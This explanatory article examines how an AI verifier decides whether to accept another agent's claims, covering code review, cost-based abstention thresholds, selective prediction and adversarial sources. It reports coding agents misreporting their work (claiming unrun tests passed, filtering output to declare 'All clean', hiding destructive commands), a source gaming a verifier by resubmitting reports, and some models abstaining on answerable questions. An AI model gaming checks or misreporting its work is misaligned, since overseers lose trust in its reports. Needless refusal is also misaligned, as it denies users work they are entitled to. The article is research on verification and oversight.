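# How an AI verifier should act when given partial evidence from an untrusted source

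## The verifier's problem and its four possible responses

An AI verifier is a model that checks the work of another AI system. It receives a claim and some evidence, and it has to decide what happens next. The claim might be that a software fix works or that a refund went through. Developers use verifiers to review code that agents write, to choose among several attempts at the same task, and to supply the reward signal when training new models. The verifier often sees only part of the evidence, and the system under review often chose that part.

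Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands in a software project, gets a bug report. It changes the code, then reports that it fixed the bug and ran ten tests. It includes the output of three tests, all passing, and gives no results for the other seven. A second model must decide whether the fix goes into the product.

The second model is the verifier. The coding agent is the source, the system that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. Its main claim is that the change removes the fault. It also makes smaller claims, "ten tests ran" and "these three passed", which could both be true even if the fix does not work. The source is untrusted because it may be mistaken or may gain from a wrong verdict. For example, an agent in training might earn reward for every accepted fix. The verifier therefore cannot assume that the source is honest.

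Partial evidence is some, but not all, of the evidence that bears on the claim. "Partial" describes how much the evidence covers, not how good it is. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) draws the same distinction for security work and notes that a passing test is evidence only of the behavior it exercises. Seven results are visibly missing from the agent's report. Tests that nobody wrote are also missing, and are harder to notice. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed a hidden set of tests. So if the agent wrote the ten tests itself, even ten passes would leave the verifier with partial evidence.

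### AI systems already check each other

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a proposed change waits in a "pull request" until someone approves and merges it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents. At least one AI reviewer had examined 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The quarterly count rose from fewer than 100 at the start of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third quarter of that year. These counts are lower bounds because some agents leave no signature. People may also have reviewed many of the same changes.

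By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer examines every proposed change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that this reviewer would have stopped about a third of them. When Anthropic announced its review tool in March 2026 in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the tool only commented on changes, and a person still had to approve them.

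That last restriction is loosening elsewhere. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its Copilot reviewer to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets a project count Copilot's approval toward the number it requires. Teams can also rely on AI approvals without such an option. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own London startup, which required approval from someone other than the change's author. In two weeks of October 2026, 71 of 263 merges had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

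### Accept, reject, abstain, request

If the verifier accepts, the fix goes into the main code, and perhaps nobody will look at it again until something breaks. If it rejects, it declares the claim false and sends the change back to the agent, ideally with a failing case to work on. If it abstains, it gives no verdict and passes the case to a person or a stronger checker, who can start from whatever the verifier found. If it requests more evidence, it asks the agent for the seven missing outputs or runs the tests itself, then chooses again among the same four responses.

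Some recent systems make these choices with ordinary program logic rather than a language model's overall impression. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, accepts only if every required check passes. It rejects if a required check proves a violation. It abstains if nothing proves a violation but some required check cannot finish, or if no check applies. A failure from a heuristic, such as a learned model of whether one text implies another, leads only to abstention. If the software project requires all ten tests, the coding agent's fix would get an abstention under this rule, because seven required results are missing and nothing has failed.

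A verifier that has a condition for accepting should request that the source meet it, and accept once it has, rather than accept conditionally. An engineer at Manji's startup approved two agent-built changes, each on the condition that a further fix would stop a doubtful figure from passing as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet.

If a technical failure occurs, such as the test machine crashing, the verifier has learned nothing about the fix and should run the test again rather than call in an expert. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) records such failures as a separate outcome, not as abstentions.

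### Why a verifier might not accept

The evidence may refute the claim, be insufficient to settle it, or be conflicting. A verdict of "not accepted" alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the next step depends on which one applies.

Suppose the verifier runs the seven missing tests, and one that reproduces the original fault still fails. That refutes the claim, so the verifier should reject it and hand over the failing test. The bar for a refutation should be high, though. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a task into required checks and treats a failed check as a refutation only if the evidence is conclusive. The failed check must also test what was claimed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done, and uses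 a later check against a claim only if both concern the same target, conditions and state of the code.

Three passes and seven missing results are thin evidence. Yang and colleagues distinguish missing support from contradiction, because missing support does not show that a claim is false. The natural step is to request the missing evidence and abstain if it is unavailable. Sun and colleagues use graded labels for such cases. An outcome is "partial" if every required check either passed or was unavailable, and "unverified" if only the agent's own record supports it. Pasted test outputs would be "unverified", whether there were three or ten, until the verifier ran a check against the delivered code. Their system ranked a good attempt first, alone or in a tie, on 30 of 36 command-line tasks that had both good and bad attempts. When the same model instead scored written records of the attempts,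 it did so on 24. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of running checks.

In a conflict, the agent's output might show a test passing while the verifier's own run shows the same test failing. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of product questions with missing and contradictory evidence, reserves the term for incompatible evidence about the same fact with no basis for resolving it, which excludes mismatches between product variants or dates. For code, this means checking whether both runs used the same revision. If they did, the verifier needs evidence about the discrepancy itself, such as repeated runs of that test, because more passing results from other tests will not resolve it. By repeating a test, an engineer at Manji's startup found that it failed in three of five local runs while the automated checks passed.

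The conflict label is also easy to misuse. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported statements in generated text, has an annotation guide that excludes the label when all the evidence supports the same conclusion and the annotator only doubts its strength, a case that counts as thin evidence instead.

Labeling schemes disagree about claims with several parts. For example, "The fault is gone on Windows and Linux" may be true of only one system. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language-model judges, labels a claim "conflicting" when the evidence supports one part and refutes another, and "refutes" only when every material part fails. *FinVerify* would reject a claim on a single proven violation. The two schemes serve different purposes. A fact-checker describes evidence to a reader, whereas a gate decides whether to accept a change, and it should reject a fix that had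 to work on Linux and doesn't.

### How a source can be unreliable

Whether further evidence helps depends on whether the source is mistaken, selectively truthful, or fabricating evidence. Research institutions have long drawn similar distinctions. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, counts omitting data as falsification if the record then misrepresents the research, and does not treat honest error as misconduct.

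One agent in the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had done all of that work, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user cared about had not changed. More evidence can reveal an error like this if the evidence doesn't depend on the same mistake. In this case, the verifier would have needed to check the pull request itself, because running more tests would not have revealed the error.

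A source can select evidence without intending to mislead. Another agent in the same study filtered a code checker's output to keep only the lines containing "Checked", and then reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error. More evidence solves the selection problem only if the source does not choose it. In the ten-test example, the three passes shown are compatible with seven failures, and a fourth pass chosen by the agent would still be compatible with six. With the complete results, the verifier would know how many tests failed.

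More material from the source does not help against fabrication, because a source that invented three outputs can invent seven more. The verifier needs a channel that the source cannot write to, such as its own run of the tests. How often agents fabricate is hard to determine. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which an agent said that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the agents never did. The count includes omissions as well as inventions, so outright fabrication can be no more common than that. Yang and colleagues classified 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims, of which 69.3%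 overstated what the work had achieved and only 3.8% misreported whether or when an action took place or what it changed. But they collected only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted to, so unnoticed fabrications would be missing.

A misreading, a flattering choice and an invented result can look the same to the verifier. On October 1, 2026, a merge script at Manji's startup logged four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and no test run for the fourth had begun before the merge. The script had read the wrong status field, though a reader of the log might well have suspected invention. The Office of Research Integrity (2025) likewise warns that what appears to be scientific misconduct may be honest error. The verifier can often act without knowing the cause. Running all ten tests itself, on the exact revision up for merging, protects against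 all three causes, but it does not show whether the tests cover the fault.

### What the mistakes cost

When a verifier accepts a false claim, someone has to fix the resulting problems later. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour. These figures exclude the time users spent between messages and any problems that nobody caught.

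A false rejection delays good work while someone redoes or defends it. In one case, an agent stated that an install command had created a certain file, which the command normally does. FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built, flagged the statement because nobody had confirmed it afterwards. About 9% of the detector's alarms were false, and it missed about 13% of the claims it should have caught, so even a purpose-built verifier makes both kinds of mistake.

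Requests and abstentions avoid an immediate error but cause delay. After Manji's startup began to enforce approvals, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. A backlog and a change to the testing system happened in the same weeks, so it is unknown how much of the increase the approvals caused. How sure a verifier should be before it accepts depends on how the harm from errors compares with the harm from delays.

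No fixed response avoids all of them. Yang and colleagues also checked 435 randomly sampled work reports and found at least one contradicted or unsupported claim in 37.24%. A verifier that accepted everything would accept all of those reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) document false reports of success in other collections. A verifier that refused everything would block the remaining 62.76% of Yang and colleagues' sample, and developers would soon ignore a verdict that never varied.

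A policy of always asking for more evidence fails when the evidence does not exist or is out of reach. A verifier therefore needs a limit on its requests and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) marks a requirement as unmet when the checking budget runs out, but attaches a missing-evidence flag so that nobody mistakes the result for a proven failure.

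*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a formal rule that limits the number of rounds. Let δ be the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, and let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a given check. The verifier keeps a running score and divides it by q after each passed check. It accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, rejects as soon as a check fails, and otherwise issues another challenge. If the last permitted round ends without a decision, it rejects. Suppose the score starts at 1, q is one half and δ is 5%. The score doubles with each pass and has to reach 20, which takes five passes. With a limit of four rounds, the verifier would reject every claim, including the true ones. A verifier that can abstain could hand the case on instead.

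## When to accept, reject or abstain

A verifier can calculate how confident it needs to be from the loss each kind of mistake causes. Suppose the team that runs the coding agent assigns a loss of 20 to merging a broken fix, 4 to sending back a working fix, and 1 to passing the case to a person. Correct verdicts have zero loss. Only the ratios matter, so the unit could be hours or dollars.

Let p be the probability that the fix works, given everything the verifier has seen. Accepting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 20(1 − p). Rejecting has an expected loss of 4p, and abstaining has a loss of 1 whatever p is. The verifier should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

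| Probability that the fix works | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of abstaining | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 3.88 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.10 | 18.00 | 0.40 | 1 | Reject |

Accepting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 20(1 − p) is below 1, or p is above 0.95. Rejecting does when 4p is below 1, or p is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.95, the verifier should abstain. Even a fix that is 90% likely to work goes to a person, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from using the person's time.

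This reasoning goes back to Chow, who studied machines that read characters in the 1950s and derived the best rule for abstaining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). (In that literature, to "reject" a case means to abstain on it, not to declare a claim false.) Chow gave all errors the same cost. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out the version with unequal error costs and credits it to Pietraszek. Write A for the cost of a false acceptance, R for the cost of a false rejection and c for the cost of abstaining. Then the verifier should:

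- accept if p > 1 − c/A
- reject if p < c/R
- abstain otherwise.

Abstaining is worthwhile for some value of p only if c is less than AR/(A + R), which is 80/24, or about 3.33, in the example. This is the largest expected loss for a verifier that must accept or reject and always picks the better option. It occurs at p = 0.83, where the verifier switches between the two because their expected losses are equal.

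The loss from abstaining also depends on how reliable the human reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer always passes working fixes but misses one broken fix in ten. Abstaining on a broken fix then carries a loss of 1 for the reviewer's time plus an expected 2 for the possible miss. Under Hu's general formulas, this moves the acceptance threshold only slightly, to 0.944, but doubles the rejection threshold to 0.5. If reviewers are fallible, the verifier should therefore reject more of the doubtful fixes itself.

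The verifier needs to know only which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Sometimes this is easy to determine. For example, if the verifier knows only that the agent's own test passed, the 53% pass rate on hidden tests in *FeatureArc* implies an expected loss of about 9.5 from accepting and 2.1 from rejecting, so it should abstain, or request more evidence if doing so adds little enough loss.

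### Coverage and selective risk

The verifier usually has to estimate p, and its estimate may be poor. If it assigns 0.95 to claims that are true only 80% of the time, the average loss per acceptance is 4 instead of 1. Developers therefore often treat the verifier's confidence as a score for ranking cases, and use cases with known answers to measure how often the verifier is right at each score.

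Giving a verdict only when confidence is high enough is called selective prediction. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines its two main measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 test cases, is at least 90% confident on 600 of them, and gets 30 of those 600 wrong. A confidence threshold of 90% then gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 70% might add 200 verdicts and 50 errors, which would raise coverage to 80% and selective risk to 10%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

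At one end of the curve, the verifier judges every case and has its ordinary error rate, say 16%. The rest of the curve depends on how well its confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If they did so perfectly, the verifier could judge 84% of cases without error and abstain on the rest. The error rate would stay near 16% however often it abstained if the scores were useless.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the other end of the curve, zero risk, for problems in which some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. A learner that abstains whenever the rules that fit its training data disagree about a case never errs. If the set of rules is finite, its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. For infinite sets, including simple linear classifiers, they show that a learner that must never err may have to abstain on everything.

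To set a threshold, a developer looks for the lowest confidence level at which the verifier's error rate is acceptable on held-out cases, meaning labeled cases not used in training. But the observed rate could be low by luck. A verifier with a true error rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 verdicts in a row right, so it takes 59 verdicts without an error, or 93 with one error, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this calculation to any number of verdicts and errors, giving the highest true error rate compatible with them at the chosen level of confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this kind of guarantee to neural networks with a method that takes a tolerable error rate from the user and finds a threshold that keeps to it with high probability.

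Capping selective risk does not necessarily minimize cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* treats the two goals as separate models. One assigns a cost to abstaining, as Chow did, and the other maximizes coverage under a limit on selective risk. The second is convenient when people can't agree on the costs, but it has two drawbacks for a verifier. It usually counts all errors alike, although five false acceptances cost 100 in the example and five false rejections cost 20. It also limits only the average error rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 900 fixes of which 1% are broken, then another 100 of which 41% are broken. Overall, 5% of the accepted fixes are broken, which meets a 5% limit. But accepting the last 100 costs 820, while passing them to a person would cost 100. A team that knows its costs should therefore check the error rate near the threshold as well as the average,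 separately for acceptances and rejections.

### Two methods for language-model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies selective prediction to models that pick the better of two responses. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and a tolerable chance of missing it, which was 10% in the experiments.

The method first needs a confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, both in the probability they gave their chosen answer and the confidence they stated. So they prompted the judge up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement may come from averaging over several prompts, because examples with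 random labels still cut the gap to 0.113.

Next, the method uses a few hundred comparisons labeled by people to set the threshold. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and computes an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people. It then lowers the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays within the target. Because the order of the tests is fixed and the search stops at the first failure, the method needs no correction for testing many thresholds.

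The last step is to arrange several judges in a cascade. A cheap model judges each case first. If it is not confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Each judge also gets an equal share of the 10% chance of failure, so the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

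Jung and colleagues repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. For summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. When they chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, coverage was similar at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs met the target. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, taking the model's confidence at face value met the target in 0.1% of runs. The cascade met it in 91% of runs, with coverage of 63.2%, and needed GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of its verdicts.

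However, the guarantee covers agreement with human annotators, who can be wrong. A judge that accepts a misleading report counts as correct if the report would persuade most annotators.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, turned to questions with right and wrong answers. One model answers a factual question and another judges whether the answer is correct, without seeing a reference answer. The method has three steps:

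1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. The method measures its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
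3. If the judge is still unsure, the system abstains.

To set the two thresholds, Badshah and colleagues ran both passes on every held-out case. For each possible pair of thresholds, they counted the verdicts and the errors and computed the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. They then kept the pair with the highest coverage among those whose bound stayed within the chosen error limit. They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using half for calibration. These are the coverage figures when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both answered and judged:

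| Benchmark | 20% error limit, no web search | 20% limit, with web search | 20% limit, with search, corrected thresholds | 5% limit, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 12% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 0% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every setting Badshah and colleagues tried. But the thresholds behind the headline results lack a full guarantee, because the bound holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and a search through many pairs can find one that did well by luck. The corrected column accounts for this search. Badshah and colleagues note that the correction is stricter than necessary, so the coverage one could guarantee lies between the two columns.

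The search results also account for less of the gain than they appear to in the table. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second prompt without search results, coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit was 57%, compared with 7% when they only asked the judge whether its first verdict was correct. Much of the improvement therefore came from the wording of the second prompt, and the retrieved evidence added the remaining 17 points.

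The last column is the most relevant to a verifier that should accept only above 0.95, and there this judge abstained on almost everything. Better confidence scores can help. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict whether the judge was right, coverage at the 5% limit rose from 0% to 71% on PopQA but fell from 12% to 0% on TriviaQA. Another small model graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the error rates are only as reliable as its grading.

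### Why an adaptive source breaks the guarantees

Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same population. Without that assumption, an error rate measured on the calibration cases is not guaranteed to hold for new ones.

Modest changes after calibration may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on the outputs of some chatbots and tested it on the outputs of others. It still met the 85% target in 91% of runs, though coverage fell to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and found that error rates stayed within their limits, even though many of the top results had changed. They still say the system should be recalibrated when the task, judge or answering model changes.

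Nobody aimed those changes at the judge's weaknesses, whereas an adaptive source changes what it shows in response to the verifier's decisions. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one false report in 100. If a coding agent can keep rewriting a false report until one version passes, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. It can then reuse whatever worked. The verifier's error rate on that agent's reports could approach 100%, even though the original 1% measurement was correct. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training that rewards accepted fixes would favor such reports.

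Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Beyond Perturbations*. They trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, on handwritten examples of eight lowercase letters. On ordinary test letters it abstained in 21.08% of cases and got 0.02% of the rest wrong. They then simulated an adversary that looked for one misread example of each letter and added 3,000 barely altered copies of each to the test set. SelectiveNet abstained only slightly more often, in 24.04% of cases, but its error rate rose to 76.78%.

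Chow's rule still holds against an untrusted source, but the verifier's estimate of p is wrong. The correct p for a report may fall from 0.97 when honest agents write such reports to 0.3 once an agent has learned to imitate them. New labeled cases from the same source would show the drop, but a threshold based on them would be valid only until the source changed again.

### Guarantees against any test cases

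Goldwasser and colleagues showed that abstention can restore a guarantee even when an adversary knows the classifier and the algorithm and chooses the test cases freely. The main requirement is that the learner sees the whole batch of unlabeled test cases before it decides where to abstain.

The Rejectron algorithm starts with a rule that fits all the training data. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many cases in the test batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining cases until no such rule disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the batch.

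This works because the true rule is one of the candidates and fits the training data. If the first rule were still wrong on many of the remaining cases, the search would find the true rule and continue, so few errors can be left when it stops. The algorithm also abstains on few ordinary cases, because every rule it uses agrees with the first rule on the training data, which come from the same population as those cases.

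The guarantee requires that the true rule belong to a known class with a limited VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It also requires that the training labels be correct and that the true rule not change between training and testing. If even the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee that errors on the test cases and abstentions on ordinary cases both stay below about 3.5%.

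The method also needs a lot of data. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many in ordinary learning. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' formula, a class with a VC dimension of 10 would need 100,000 labeled examples and an equally large test batch to bring the limit on errors down to about 6% of the whole batch. If the verifier abstained on 90% of the batch, errors on 6% of it would mean that most of its verdicts were wrong.

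There is also no fixed limit on how often the method abstains on the adversary's cases. If the adversary replaces every case in the batch, the method may abstain on all of them. Abstaining on all the adversary's cases could be the right outcome for a verifier, since a manipulative source would get no fixes accepted and most honest reports in the same batch would still get verdicts. But someone would have to review every case the verifier abstained on.

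Judging reports in batches, as Goldwasser and colleagues do with test data, would let a language-model verifier detect that hundreds of near-identical reports had come in that day. It would miss this if it judged each report as it arrived. Their experiments used a simplified method that trains a second classifier to tell the test batch from ordinary data, and abstains on cases that clearly belong to the batch. At a suitable threshold, this method kept errors low and abstained on few ordinary handwritten letters.

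The full guarantee does not hold when the evidence is partial, because it requires that the same evidence always call for the same verdict. In the coding example, a working fix and a broken one can both come with the same three passing tests, so no rule based on those tests can be right about both. A source that selects its evidence can also change how often those passing tests accompany a broken fix without changing anything the verifier sees, so comparing reports across a batch would not reveal the change.

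## Whether language models abstain when the evidence does not settle the claim

A confidence threshold helps only if the verifier detects when the evidence falls short and acts on that. Language models often decide for or against a claim that the evidence does not settle, even when the prompt offers "not enough evidence" and "conflicting" as verdicts. How often they do this depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and some of the newest models instead abstain on questions they could answer.

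*Cherry-pick Override* measured the first problem on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A judge read each claim with the evidence AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, then answered "supports", "refutes", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". The test used 285 claims, of which the annotators had labeled 150 as conflicting and 35 as lacking evidence. The judges did not search for evidence themselves, so a failed search cannot explain a one-sided verdict.

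A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. In about half of those cases, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Four newer models, each judging alone, took a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims:

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | Same claims, neutral prompt | Took a side on claims lacking evidence |
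|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |

The standard prompt strongly favored "conflicting". It listed four situations in which judges should use that label and not "refutes", and it gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and explained each in a few words. With it, every judge took a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims. A developer who adds a "conflicting" option without explaining when to use it would probably get results closer to those from the neutral prompt.

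The last column shows that the problem is not specific to conflict, though that column covers only 35 claims. A low rate can be misleading. Mistral Small 4 took a side least often on conflicting claims, but it also called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting.

### Doubts about the labels

These percentages measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, which may be wrong. One claim in the "conflicting" group is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel's answer of "refutes" counted as an error, but a reader could defend it because the exception is so narrow.

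AVeriTeC reports substantial agreement among its annotators but gives no separate figure for the "conflicting" label. For *Cherry-pick Override*, two reviewers relabeled 20 of the claims using the same written rules. One found three claims whose conflict should stand and the other found two, but they did not agree on any of them. A separate reading of the same 20 found that nine were too vague to be true or false, usually because they gave no date or relied on an undefined word such as "unfair". The planned full review never took place.

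The true error rate is therefore unknown. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable, because each judge was tested on the same claims with the same labels both times.

### Recognizing a conflict without acting on it

A judge might take a side because it failed to detect the conflict in the evidence, or because it detected the conflict and took a side anyway. To distinguish these cases, *Cherry-pick Override* gave each judge the claim and the same evidence again in a new conversation that did not include the first verdict. The judge had to report whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and back each side with an exact quotation.

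GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62%). On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. The other two judges' results on this question are inconclusive because they failed a check set in advance, which required them to find a conflict in at least 70% of the claims they had called conflicting. They found one in only 56% and 54%.

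The second question draws attention to the conflict, so the judge's answer does not show that it considered the conflict when it wrote its verdict. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list included such evidence for 23.

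Agents that analyze data show a similar gap between recognizing that evidence is insufficient and abstaining. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents biology questions and datasets from which they had removed the relevant evidence. In one run, the question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data, then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". In 35% of all such runs, agents said that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

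Those agents had to choose one of the listed answers. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude agents earned less than half as much credit for giving the original answer without the evidence, and their accuracy on intact data did not change. A verifier should therefore always have such an option, but it alone does not remove all the errors.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which they could discover a reason to stop. GPT-5.5 failed to stop properly in 32.3% of these runs, and in most of the failures (28.1% of all runs) it had already seen the reason to stop. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 20.6% and 17.5%. The agents may not have understood the information they saw, so these results are weaker evidence of a gap between recognition and action than the quotations and lists.

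### What reduces the errors, and at what price

Prompt wording had the largest effect in *Cherry-pick Override*. Compared with the neutral prompt, the standard prompt prevented 23 to 57 wrong decisions per judge on the roughly 150 conflicting claims. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a definition of "conflicting" and an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes" worked about as well as the full prompt. The two open-weight models also needed the detailed conditions and examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether the standard prompt also produced more false "conflicting" labels, so a developer who copies that prompt should also test it on one-sided claims.

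Several safeguards can be added on top of the panel's vote. One is a separate model that splits the claim into parts and blocks a one-sided verdict if the evidence on any part is mixed. All of them made the panel take a side less often on conflicting claims, but they also cost it correct verdicts on one-sided ones:

| Rule for the three-model panel | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
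|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| Take a side only if no model says "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
| Take a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Block the verdict if a separate model finds mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Block on mixed evidence, and require confidence of 0.90 | 6.0% | 56% |

Whether a single "conflicting" vote should block the verdict depends on how common conflicts are. More than half of the test claims were conflicting, but in AVeriTeC's development set only 38 of 500 are, and 427 are one-sided. At the rates in the table, this rule would prevent about three wrong decisions on the 38 conflicting claims and block about 47 correct verdicts on the 427 one-sided claims. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong decision is much worse than having a person review the claim, as it is for a broken fix in the coding example.

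Having the judge list the evidence first helped three of the four newer models, all but Mistral Small 4. It prevented 17 wrong decisions by GPT-5.6 Terra but added 11 false "conflicting" labels. For gpt-oss-120b, it prevented 14 wrong decisions and added no false "conflicting" labels.

### Some models abstain too little and others too much

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the user has not stated it. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models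 register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

Those models are now old, and many current ones do better. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about changes in land, which they answer from satellite images or with "insufficient evidence". Ten models chose "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was the right answer, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36, but it also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognizing something in an image. It typically stopped after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. A model can do well on both kinds of question. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained correctly in 35 of the 36 runs and wrongly in only 4.2% of the recognition runs.

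*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. A model that doesn't know the answer has reason to abstain in both versions, so some of the abstentions when the right answer was present may be appropriate. Still, a high abstention rate does not show that a model abstains in the right cases.

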